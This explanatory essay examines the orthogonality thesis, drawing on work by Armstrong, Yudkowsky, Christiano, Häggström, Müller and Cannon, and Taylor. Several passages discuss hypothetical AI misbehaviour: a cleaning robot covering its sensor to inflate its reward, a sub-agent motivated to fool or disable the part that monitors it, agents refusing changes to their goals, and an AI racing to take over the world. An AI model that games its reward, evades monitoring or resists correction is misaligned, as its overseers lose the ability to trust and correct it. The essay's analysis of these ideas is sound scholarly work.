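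*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a more general form of the rule for agents that act over time. Its utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far, which is everything the agent has done and perceived. The agent adds up these numbers over the future, giving later ones less weight. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the number is the latest reward. For the robot, that reward would be X. To use Y, the designers would also have to specify how to estimate the state of the floor from what the robot had done and sensed.

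Many agents have no separate utility function. Armstrong himself gave neural networks, evolved programs and humans as examples, and he made other arguments to cover them.

Applying the rule exactly would also take an impossibly large amount of computing. The formula refutes claims about all possible minds, but its clearest examples are agents larger than the worlds they live in. Arbital's article points to later work on "tiling agents", which can reason about their own successors and still leave the choice of U open. As of early 2017, their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size *n* took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, increasing *n* from 5 to 6 would raise the number of steps from about 4 billion to about 18 quintillion.

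Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on the critic. He argues that anyone who thinks all AIs will come to value sapient life must hold that engineers could make these calculations efficient for protecting life but never for making paperclips. Paul Christiano was unconvinced. He called the case of agents with unlimited computing the only robust argument for orthogonality, and said that it had no bearing on efficiency. That seems right, because the formula supports the weak version for idealised agents but doesn't settle whether a realistic agent could pursue some goals more efficiently than others.

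The formula passes both tests for proving too much. Yudkowsky notes that no obvious counterpart to U would let a designer choose what an otherwise effective agent thinks 2 + 2 equals. The agent uses arithmetic in its world model and in computing the formula's sum, so a wrong answer would make both wrong. Circular preferences don't fit the formula because they would require U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. But this also limits "any goal" to goals that a utility function can express.

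### Doing the same work for pay

The aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip help to define the strong version of the thesis. They also provide an argument for it:

1. If someone offered people enough money for paperclips, they could work out good ways to make them.
2. Their reasoning would be about what leads to more paperclips. The money would give them a reason to do it, but it wouldn't help them find the answer.
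3. Some other possible mind could do the same reasoning and act directly on the result.
4. Therefore some possible mind makes paperclips without pay, at least as well as people would for money.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses the example of microscopic titanium cubes instead. A person who had to sell cubes to feed a family would keep selling them even after finding them boring, unless another job paid as well. A mind whose calculations about cubes led directly to action would not stop either, because boredom would play no part in how it chose its actions.

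Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that an agent that wants resources only to make paperclips can gather them almost as well as one that wants them for their own sake, because any competent agent already has to manage long chains of means and ends. To make paperclips, an agent might need to control more matter, which could require exploring space with probes it has to build first. Some twenty steps further down, it is laying rails for a cart of titanium. Each step must avoid undermining the ones above it. Most of the thinking goes into problems like how to build a probe, which are much the same whether the final goal is paperclips or resources.

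According to the same page, some goals could take more computation to pursue. An agent that wanted flourishing lives might spend 5% more computation on checks, such as checking that none of its own processes were sentient. It would accept this because a more efficient helper that hoarded resources and never gave them back would be worse than useless to it. Such an agent could therefore still be competent, but the extra 5% would only roughly meet the 95% standard that Yudkowsky suggested for the strong version, and would fail Christiano's stricter one.

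Christiano suspected that extra work of this kind might be hard to avoid. The strong version requires large parts of an agent's thinking to be mostly independent of its goals, and he doubted that this was possible at every scale. If information about goals filled only a tiny fraction of a system's storage and internal communication, it could guide behaviour only in broad outline. Systems with more complex goals might then have to do at least slightly more work.

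Geraschenko's more basic complaint was that the argument seemed to be about how hard goals are to achieve, not how hard they are to hold. The third premise is supposed to connect the two by assuming that we could separate a person's skill at making paperclips from the hunger, ambition or family loyalty that made the money matter, and that the skill would survive.

Armstrong suggested a design that leaves an agent's original motive in place. A gun to the head can make some people do almost anything, and it doesn't change how intelligent they are. An engineer could build both the threat and the threatened agent into one machine. One part would measure progress towards a goal, such as making more paperclips, and would punish or erase the rest of the machine if progress stopped. The rest would only have to be intelligent and want to survive. Armstrong described a similar design modelled on a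 company and an employee, with an internal reward in place of wages.

The combined machine would pursue whatever the gunman part could measure. But the threatened part would still want only to survive, so it would have a reason to fool or disable the gunman part, much as the cleaning robot has a reason to cover its sensor. Armstrong thought a human-like victim would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages do. If so, the threat would no longer be needed, but his view is a guess about human psychology and may not hold for other minds.

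The payment argument doesn't extend to the belief that 2 + 2 = 5. People could easily be paid to say that the answer was 5, but they would still use 4 when they counted the money, which a mind that really used 5 couldn't do. The argument doesn't extend to circular preferences either. Aliens with circular preferences among three options couldn't write a price list for them, because each price would have to be higher than the next, all the way round.

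### What a denier must believe

The main argument in Armstrong's 2013 paper reasons from what someone who rejects the thesis would have to believe. It starts with AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designers connect to it. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. But we can imagine an agent with AIXI's resources trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible.

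To deny the thesis is to say that for some goal G this would fail. Armstrong lists what else the denier would have to accept:

- No efficient algorithm in the real world can have goal G.
- A being with goal G and unlimited resources could not design one.
- A highly motivated human society could not design one in a million years.
- A highly motivated human society could not achieve G by its own efforts.
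- No alien society could do so either.
- No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to follow G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong called these "extraordinarily strong claims" and inferred that no such goal exists, within the limits he had set on complexity and on goals about the agent's own intelligence. If he was right, efficient agents with almost any goal could exist, as the weak version of the thesis holds. The argument does not show that every goal is equally easy to pursue.

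The list is less impressive than it looks, because Armstrong says that the later claims all follow from the first. We could also write most of the same list about efficient agents that believe 2 + 2 = 5. No society could design one, even with a million years to try, and no training or evolution would produce one, yet these claims don't seem extraordinary. The paperclip list differs in its claim that a society would fail to make paperclips through its own efforts. Armstrong thought this went against everything we know about human nature, and people plainly could make paperclips if they had a strong enough reason.

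A critic can accept that and still deny that any intelligent agent could want paperclips as a final goal, because the people would be making them for some other purpose. Armstrong avoids this objection by treating the whole society as an algorithm with goal G. Like the payment argument, his argument therefore relies on the inference that something that can be done well for a reward could also be done well for its own sake.

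Armstrong then argued that if people could build human-level AIs at all, they could build one with any goal that a human has ever had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. Engineers could widen the range by combining agents, or by making an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's plans. He accepted that this made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, without proving it.

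For superintelligent AIs, he added an argument about oracles, systems that accurately answer questions about the world. Suppose people can build both an oracle and a human-level AI with goal G. The AI could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together, they would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks no superintelligence could have this goal must therefore think nobody could build the oracle.

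This is the expected-utility rule divided between two machines: the oracle supplies the probabilities and the human-level AI supplies U. It passes the tests for the same reasons. A human-level AI that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would garble the oracle's answers, and one with circular preferences might find no option best. The hard part is thinking of good options. If a plan involves 100 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans, far too many for a human-level AI to ask about one by one, so the oracle would have to suggest good plans as well as predict their results.

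Armstrong also argued against the view that all superintelligences will converge on a few goals. Designers with other goals would try to prevent convergence, and the view implies that they would fail even if they expected it. He asked why their failures should narrow the range of goals, when accidents and faulty programming could just as well widen it. A self-improving AI would also have a reason to resist convergence, because it would be less likely to achieve its goals if they changed.

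### Whether agents keep their goals

Yudkowsky illustrates this last point with a story about Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. If we offered him a pill that would make him want to kill, he would refuse it, because he would expect to commit murders after taking it. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become an agent that cared about sapient life. The general argument is:

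1. The agent foresees how it would act if it had a different goal.
2. It judges that future by the goal it has now.
3. With a different goal, it would do less to serve its present one.
4. Therefore it chooses to keep its present goal.

The argument supports keeping whichever goal the robot already has. The robot that wants a high X expects an X of 0.9 from covering its sensor. If it rewrote itself to want Y, it would sweep instead and get an X of 0.8, so it declines. By the same reasoning, a robot that wants Y won't switch to X, because it expects a Y of 0.8 from sweeping and would get a Y of 0 after the switch.

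Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this result. In their example, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent judged the future by the utility function it would have afterwards, the change would look perfect, because every future would get the highest possible score. If it judges by its current utility function and foresees that it would stop trying to win, it has no reason to type the command. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current utility function.

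Not every system meets these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that the goal itself must not favour being changed, and notes that common kinds of reinforcement learning break at least one condition. Model-free agents, for example, learn which actions pay off without predicting and evaluating future scenarios. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations in which an agent that judged by its current reward function still failed to preserve it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) found in a theoretical analysis that if an agent optimises imperfectly, repeated self-modification can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially.

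Sometimes an agent would change its goals on purpose. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate. He also suggests that an agent might delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part took more resources than it was worth.

Southan, Ward and Semler challenged the argument more directly in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends that day painting and doesn't press the button, so she is working towards the goal while she has it. On the second day she does nothing, but she no longer has the goal. They conclude that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had.

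In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic answered that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and keeping the goal is necessary for getting one. This seems right if her goal is about the wall, which stays unpainted whether or not she minds. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could judge each future moment by whatever goal it had at that moment, and that such an agent would want to switch to very easy goals. So not every conceivable agent with a goal will protect it. For orthogonality, it is enough that agents that judge by their present goals are possible. Southan, Ward and Semler don't deny this. They argue that dropping a goal need not be irrational, but they don't claim that intelligence requires it.

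One objection to the stability argument is that it would make all beliefs as stable as goals. Someone who thinks the sky is green would expect the belief that it is blue to be false, so they wouldn't want to adopt it. Yudkowsky replies that an agent that understands its sensors will plan to look at the sky and believe what the evidence supports. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to make its goal depend on a sensor reading, because it wouldn't expect that to produce more paperclips.

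Geraschenko's objection is harder to answer. He accepted that self-modifying agents will try to preserve their preferences, "but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so". An agent that protected its circular preferences would also protect the flaw that kept costing it pennies. Yudkowsky thought the stability argument no longer supported circular preferences, and cited the tiling agents as designs that seem to keep arbitrary goals. But an agent's wish to keep a goal does not show that the goal won't limit its abilities. A defender still needs the expected-utility rule or the payment argument to show that. If either works, stability extends the weak version to agents that can rewrite themselves, because being able to change a strange goal would not give them a reason to change it.

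## Objections from reason and moral truth

The argument that agents keep their goals assumes that an agent judges every proposal by the goals it already has. Many people doubt that a brilliant mind would do this for ever. At some point, they think, it would ask whether paperclips were worth making, see that they were not, and stop. Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
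2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. Grasping a moral truth moves any agent to act on it.
4. This motive would override the agent's other goals.

If all four are true, and morality does not favour making paperclips, no highly intelligent agent could go on making them at everyone else's expense. Even the weak version of the orthogonality thesis would then be false. The argument depends on the word "any", because if intelligent agents only tended to become moral, the exceptions would be examples of the combination that the weak version allows.

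In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström calls a similar set of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, because philosophers dispute every part. Someone who gave each of the argument's four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about 41%. Armstrong wanted people who expect a smart AI to work out the right morality to argue for that view instead of treating it as the default.

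### Discovering moral truths

Philosophers call the belief in such truths moral realism. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% preferred anti-realism.

*Against Coercion* (2026) shows how a realist might apply this to machines. If moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, people discover them rather than invent them, so an AI could discover them too. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But the paper gives only a "decent chance" that humans and AI would come to agree, which is much less than the objection needs.

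Some defenders of orthogonality reject moral realism. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion, one commenter borrowed a comparison between chess and suicide chess, in which the players try to lose. The rules are nearly the same but the goals are opposite, so a player can't learn which goal to have by studying the rules. The commenter thought people couldn't learn which goal to have in life from the laws of physics either. Another commenter, a firm moral realist, still accepted the orthogonality thesis. On that view, an AI could work out that making paperclips was wrong and keep making them.

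The premise that intelligent agents would discover moral truths is more plausible. Someone who is better at reasoning in general should usually be better at moral reasoning. Dung discusses a hypothesis from the philosopher Peter Railton. Citing evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, Railton suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations might depend on each other. If so, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. But Railton did not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

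Dung also mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about intelligence itself, because those scientists also had human emotions and upbringings. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, and use the orthogonality thesis to argue against relying on it.

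Existing AI systems already give sensible answers to many moral questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports asking a language model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and whether it would consider giving every living human a tumour to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is a good reply to the assumption that a superintelligence would misunderstand morality or take its instructions absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do, because a model can recognise the right answer without being motivated to act on it.

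Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that current language models do not reason morally at all, because they predict the next word and cannot derive their own moral principles. This is hard to reconcile with Lu's own approach, which judges a capacity by what a system can do rather than by its internal process. Testing a model is the way to find out whether it can derive and defend a moral principle.

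The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness. A robot that gets its sums wrong eventually reaches for a screw that isn't there, so it has a reason to correct the mistake in order to predict and plan. It is less clear what would go wrong for an agent with a mistaken view of morality. A commenter in the online discussion imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist becoming more and more intelligent. Each might remove every inconsistency from their views and still favour their own country, because that preference came from history and not from logic. A realist could reply that at least one of them had missed a moral truth, but would still need to explain why more intelligence was bound to reveal it.

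### Moral internalism

People who conclude that they ought to do something usually feel some pull towards doing it. Moral internalism is the view that this connection is necessary. In the common form stated by Bromwich (2013), anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something will be motivated to do it. Externalists disagree and cite amoralists, people who seem to make sincere moral judgements without feeling any such pull. Their examples include psychopaths and people with depression. In the 2020 survey, about 41% of metaethicists leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism.

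If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would be both realists and internalists (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower, since realists are, according to Dung, more likely than others to be externalists. Many philosophers who accept the objection's first premise therefore reject its third.

The common form of internalism is about moral judgements, whether or not they are true. On this view, someone who sincerely but wrongly judged that they ought to burn down a library would feel some motivation to do it. The objection needs a universal form, in which moral truth motivates any mind that understands it. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* warns against confusing the common form with similar views, such as the one that a person has a moral obligation only if they would, perhaps under ideal circumstances, be motivated to meet it. The Stanford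 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* also separates views about what it takes for a reason to exist from views about what it takes to judge that one has a reason.

The common form of internalism holds that sincere moral judgements always motivate. Dung argues that it doesn't follow that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would be motivated to be good, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give wise advice but never feel any motivation to behave well. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be right or wrong. The professor may be using the words without meaning them, or may lack the concepts.

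The table applies each view to a superintelligence that writes equally good papers on ethics and wants only paperclips.

| View | Claim | Could this superintelligence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | A sincere moral judgement can leave the judge unmoved | Yes, and it may know that killing is wrong |
| Common internalism | A sincere moral judgement always motivates the judge | Yes, but it makes no sincere moral judgements |
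| Conditional internalism | A sincere moral judgement motivates a judge who is, for example, psychologically normal | Yes, if it is not psychologically normal |
| Universal internalism | Moral truth motivates any mind that understands it | No, if writing such papers requires understanding |

Only universal internalism rules out this superintelligence. On the common view, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Philosophers would only have to describe what it said differently, which Dung calls "not comforting."

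The objection therefore succeeds only if, in a single sense of "grasp", intelligence is enough to grasp moral truths and grasping them always motivates. If grasping a moral truth means reasoning well about morality, intelligence may well bring it, but amoralists give us reason to doubt that it always motivates. If it includes being moved to act, it motivates by definition, but intelligence might not be enough to produce it.

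One could argue that nobody fully understands agony without seeing a reason to prevent it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute a broader claim to Immanuel Kant, that greater rationality or intelligence improves both moral insight and the motivation to act on it. Hume denied this. To defeat the weak version of the thesis, a defender of Kant's view would have to show that the connection holds for every highly intelligent mind, not just for people.

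Lu doubts that theories about human morality apply to AI without substantial revision. Lu proposes that an AI would have its own ethics if it could derive moral principles, intend to follow them and revise them on reflection. These capacities are separate, so a system could be very good at deriving principles but have no intention of following them. Lu would deny that such a system had its own ethics, much as many internalists would deny that it made sincere moral judgements.

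### When motives compete

A moral motive might also be too weak to change what an agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) describes moral judgements as typically motivating us "at least to some degree". Suppose the cleaning robot still wants a high X but has learned that deceiving its owners is wrong, and gives honest work an extra value of *w*. Sweeping is worth 0.8 + *w* to the robot and covering the sensor is worth 1, so it will sweep only if *w* is more than 0.2. If *w* is 0.1, the robot has some moral motive to sweep but still covers the sensor.

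Universal internalism would therefore rule out an agent that wanted only paperclips, but not one that cared a little about morality and far more about paperclips. To rule out the second agent, the objection needs its last premise, that the moral motive always outweighs other motives. Everyday experience gives this premise little support, since people often do what they believe is wrong. An agent that calmly preferred paperclips would not be suffering from weakness of will, so the premise would not follow even if weakness of will were a human defect that a better mind would lack.

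The same point bears on the three ways Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. First, an agent could have desires that override its motivating beliefs. As with the robot with a low *w*, this works only if the moral motive can lose, so it amounts to denying the objection's last premise. Second, an agent could be intelligent without having motivating beliefs. This seems more robust, because an agent could apparently predict and plan well without them. Third, a system could be too alien to have human-like beliefs or desires. This is the hardest to assess. If the system predicts events, something in it must function much like beliefs, and if it pursues a goal, something must function much like desires. Bostrom needs these parts to differ from ours in whatever feature allows a human belief to motivate. For the weak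 version of the thesis, it would be enough for one of the three ways to work for each tractable goal.

Intelligence might also make an agent benevolent in ways that don't depend on moral truth. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered whether an agent might find benevolence useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each route to be either insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design. For example, an agent that is benevolent only because it finds benevolence useful has no reason to stay benevolent when that changes.

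### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit used an imaginary man to argue that some preferences are irrational in themselves. The man cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, and he has no further reason for this preference.

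The man can still plan well. Suppose an operation would cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 unit on Wednesday. He multiplies future Tuesday pain by 0 and other pain by 1, so he scores the operations 0 and 1 and books Tuesday. He might also find the best surgeon in the country and predict exactly how much the operation will hurt. Bostrom took no position on whether the man is irrational, but argued that he is "not necessarily unintelligent". If Parfit was right, full rationality requires some sensitivity to good reasons that intelligence, in Bostrom's narrow sense, does not.

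The man's preference would predictably lose him money, as circular preferences would, because once Tuesday arrives he cares about his pain as much as anyone would. On Monday, he might pay a penny to have the operation on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, he might pay another penny to put it off for a week, and he could go on paying every Tuesday without ever having the operation. If he were good at prediction, he would foresee this and might sign a contract on Monday that prevented him from cancelling.

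The philosopher Sharon Street defended a more consistent version of the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Her man, Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays, when he becomes as detached from it as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't suffer from the pain in the ordinary way, so his willingness to schedule it for a Tuesday no longer seems obviously irrational. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises Street's argument and replies to it.

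The blog post objects that Indy disregards suffering on Tuesdays because he is detached from it then, not because of the day itself. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. To test whether he really disregards Tuesdays, the post offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday from a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday, so that his detachment does not protect him. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, his preference looks as strange as the one Parfit described.

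This is a good objection to Street's example, because a man who doesn't suffer on Tuesdays is different from a man who suffers and doesn't care. But the post's conclusion that real indifference is irrational still rests on intuition, and someone who thinks reason never judges final goals need not accept it. The dispute makes little difference to the orthogonality thesis, because even if a man who chose the machine on Tuesday were irrational, he could still predict his agony perfectly and carry out his plan without a mistake.

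### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for fearing AI exploits the difference between these narrower and broader ideas of a good mind. They reconstruct the case as follows:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence.

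Müller and Cannon say that "superintelligent" in the first premise means better than humans in virtually all domains of interest, including ethics and reflection on one's goals. In the second premise, "intelligence" means skill at achieving whatever goals one has. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes its meaning between the premises. If both premises use the broad meaning, Müller and Cannon think the second becomes doubtful, since people with general intelligence do reflect on their goals and sometimes change them.

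Müller and Cannon also doubt that the narrow meaning can support the first premise. To become dangerous, a program that plays the board game Go would have to look beyond the board and realise that it can't win if someone switches it off. They ask why a program that could think of this would be unable to think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They say the line between the thoughts it can and can't have "seems to be arbitrary".

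Häggström replies that such a program could consider all of these thoughts. An agent can consider a claim without concluding that it is true, and greater intelligence can make a false conclusion less likely. For example, a more intelligent agent would be less likely to decide that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping promises is not better when it doesn't change the number of wins.

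This reply is not enough on its own, because an intelligent program would also know what humans mean by "better". Häggström therefore considers meanings that do not depend on the program's goal. The program could correctly conclude that killing everyone would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering, and still not care. A commenter in the online discussion made the same point about the orthogonality thesis, which allows agents to consider any claim but does not require the claim to motivate them. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the thought about being switched off is useful to the program only in that it is relevant to winning.

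Müller and Cannon illustrate general intelligence with an army general, who keeps redefining the problem as a battle changes, while a foot soldier just follows orders. The general may even decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But that decision still serves the aim of winning the war, so it shows that an agent can radically revise its intermediate goals without questioning its final one. Their example of an adult playing chess with a young child supports their case better. The adult lets the child win, having decided that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. But the adult may have wanted to please the child all along.

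Häggström thinks an agent would sometimes reflect on its final goal but would rarely change it, because it would judge any replacement by the goal it already had. In one of his exceptions, a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maximiser to care about ecosystems instead. The more powerful AI will destroy the maximiser and its paperclips if the maximiser refuses, and will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

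Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why the maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its final goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible, which the four-premise objection denies. To avoid the circularity, a defender needs an independent reason to think such a goal is possible, such as the expected-utility rule.

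One commenter offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample to Müller and Cannon because it is extremely capable and never changes its goal. Another replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, and Müller and Cannon had already written that such systems cannot revise them. AIXI-tl may therefore not count as a general intelligence in their sense, but that would not make it safe. Someone worried about AI could drop the word "superintelligent" and claim only that a system good enough at prediction and planning across many domains might escape human control. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable AI of the narrow kind could do great damage, but deny that it would be superintelligent.

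Dung answers the point about human reflection in two ways. People may revise many of their ambitions but not their basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and a maximiser's desire for paperclips might be like one of those drives. Or humans and AI systems may simply differ. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows what kind of AI people will build, so Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, which may depend on its design. Even if an AI were bound to change its mind, it might do so too late. A commenter imagined one that destroyed all life and spent 30 million years proving theorems about Go before concluding that Go didn't matter.

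Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the case for AI risk. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for a superintelligence to find out. They think someone who claimed this could no longer discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he doubts moral realism and debates ethics almost every day. The other repair is to suppose that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon say this would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Dung treats this possibility as part of what the thesis allows, since an AI could give the best answers in the world about what it ought to do and have no desire to do it.

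Even if the four-premise objection succeeds, the result might not be good for humans. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes the moral truth is that we should maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this truth would convert as much matter as possible into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested that designers who could still choose the AI's values have it convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for humans.

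## Whether learning and competition tie goals to intelligence

A critic can accept that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and still doubt that anyone will build one. Real agents have limited computing power, acquire their goals through training, and may have to compete with other agents. Each of these conditions could make some goals more likely than others. If that tendency were strong enough, the bold version of the orthogonality thesis would be false. If the tendency arose because certain goals made agents less capable, the strong version would be false too.

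### The cost of an outside goal

Paul Christiano's doubts in the Arbital discussion were about efficiency. Yudkowsky had put his confidence in orthogonality at 99%. Christiano thought this was much too high, even if orthogonality only required an agent with an arbitrary goal to be half as efficient as its rivals, though he was willing to call that weaker version at least "very likely".

One of his worries was about competition inside a large agent. Suppose the agent contains many processes that can grow and copy themselves. Some will be good at serving the agent's goal, and others will just be good at spreading. An agent that wants paperclips must keep working to stop the second kind from crowding out the first. An agent that only wants to expand its influence could put less effort into this and let its character change to match whichever processes won.

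He also suggested that some useful algorithms might work by optimising a sensory signal. The cleaning robot can read X at any moment, so it can grade each of its parts by how much that part raises X. To use the same method to pursue Y, it would have to keep checking that the sensor still reflected the state of the floor. If this checking took 4% of the robot's resources however large the robot became, the robot would meet Yudkowsky's standard of 95% efficiency but fail Christiano's, which requires the gap to shrink towards zero.

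Arbital's article attributes a more worrying possibility to Christiano, though not as his leading hypothesis. A powerful agent might be able to keep only some goals stable, because it could properly supervise only goals about its sense data when retraining its own parts. Goals that are good for humans might then be among those it couldn't keep. Christiano thought human values were much more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips, and that most ways for orthogonality to fail would be bad news. For example, designers who cared about Y would have no use for a robot that could only ever want a high X.

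Yudkowsky's point that a paperclip maximiser would do useful research without being curious doesn't really resolve these worries. An agent might fully understand that policing its own parts takes a lot of resources and still have to use them.

Yudkowsky also suggested that an agent with human values would hardly be at a disadvantage if it were 95% as efficient as its rivals, even in a contest to take over the world. Christiano mostly agreed. He imagined two projects racing, with chance making each one's productivity vary by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. By the same calculation, a project that was only half as productive would win about 24% of the time. Christiano worried more that people might badly misjudge the size of the loss, convincing themselves that an approach was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001% as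 effective.

Neither of them had any measurements. Christiano said his examples mattered less than his general point that nobody understands powerful agents well enough to be 99% sure. That seems a fair criticism of the 99% figure, but it isn't much of a reason to think the strong version is false.

### Goals and beliefs that change together

The expected-utility rule keeps an agent's world model, planning and goal separate, but many trained systems don't. Planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computing, so engineers often train a network to go straight from a situation to an action. *Orthogonality is expensive* explains that this does the planning in advance but makes the system less flexible. A robot that learned in training to drape cloths over sensors might be hopeless at sweeping if its designers suddenly started rewarding it for that instead.

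This is a good reason to doubt that efficient agents will be able to switch freely between goals while they operate. It doesn't show that any particular goal takes extra computation to pursue. A network trained to sweep and a network trained to cover the sensor could take equally little computation to run, and the strong version requires only that.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor (2024) makes a broader case against separating goals from intelligence. Taylor rejects both the strong version of orthogonality and the opposite extreme, "diagonality", in which final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor instead argues that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents want the same thing. On this view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thinking and goals that stay the same.

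Taylor's most concrete argument is about ontology, meaning an agent's picture of what exists. An agent has to express its goal in terms of that picture, and learning changes it. Suppose the cleaning robot wants the floor to be free of dirt, and then learns about bacteria, floor wax and molecules. Its old concept of dirt doesn't settle whether a polished floor covered in bacteria is clean, or whether wax is a kind of dirt, but the robot has to decide somehow to go on cleaning.

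In the comments on the essay, Taylor compares this to having the wrong plan of a house. Someone who discovers that the house has more rooms than the plan shows, with doors in different places, can't match the plan to the house without distorting something. Changes in physics have been like this. Taylor thinks nobody has a satisfactory way to carry a goal across such a change, and infers that intelligence and goals are linked through ontology.

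A simpler link is that intelligence limits which goals an agent can have. Taylor's example is that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty. Defenders of orthogonality can accept this, since Bostrom already made an exception for goals too complex for an unintelligent mind.

Taylor also argues that we can redescribe an agent's beliefs as goals and its goals as beliefs. An agent that follows the expected-utility rule chooses its action by adding up terms of the form P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*), where *w* is a way the world might be and *a* is an action. Only the product affects the choice, so if we multiply the probability of some worlds and divide the utilities in those worlds by the same amount, the agent will act exactly as before.

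For example, suppose a robot has time to clean one room and doesn't know whether guests are coming. Two different sets of beliefs and utilities lead to the same choice:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that guests come | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Utility of a clean living room, with guests / without | 4 / 1 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Utility of a clean kitchen, with guests / without | 2 / 2 | 1.25 / 5 |
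| Expected utility of cleaning the living room | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected utility of cleaning the kitchen | 2 | 2 |

Both robots clean the living room. If they learned whether guests were coming, they would still act alike, choosing the living room if guests were coming and the kitchen if not. Taylor argues that since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, and we can't tell from behaviour where beliefs stop and goals start, intelligence probably affects goals too.

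Taylor regards this as one of the weaker arguments in the essay, and it has a gap. Although it shows that an observer can't always tell an agent's goals from its beliefs, the engineers who built Robot A could still know which numbers they entered as utilities, and could have entered others.

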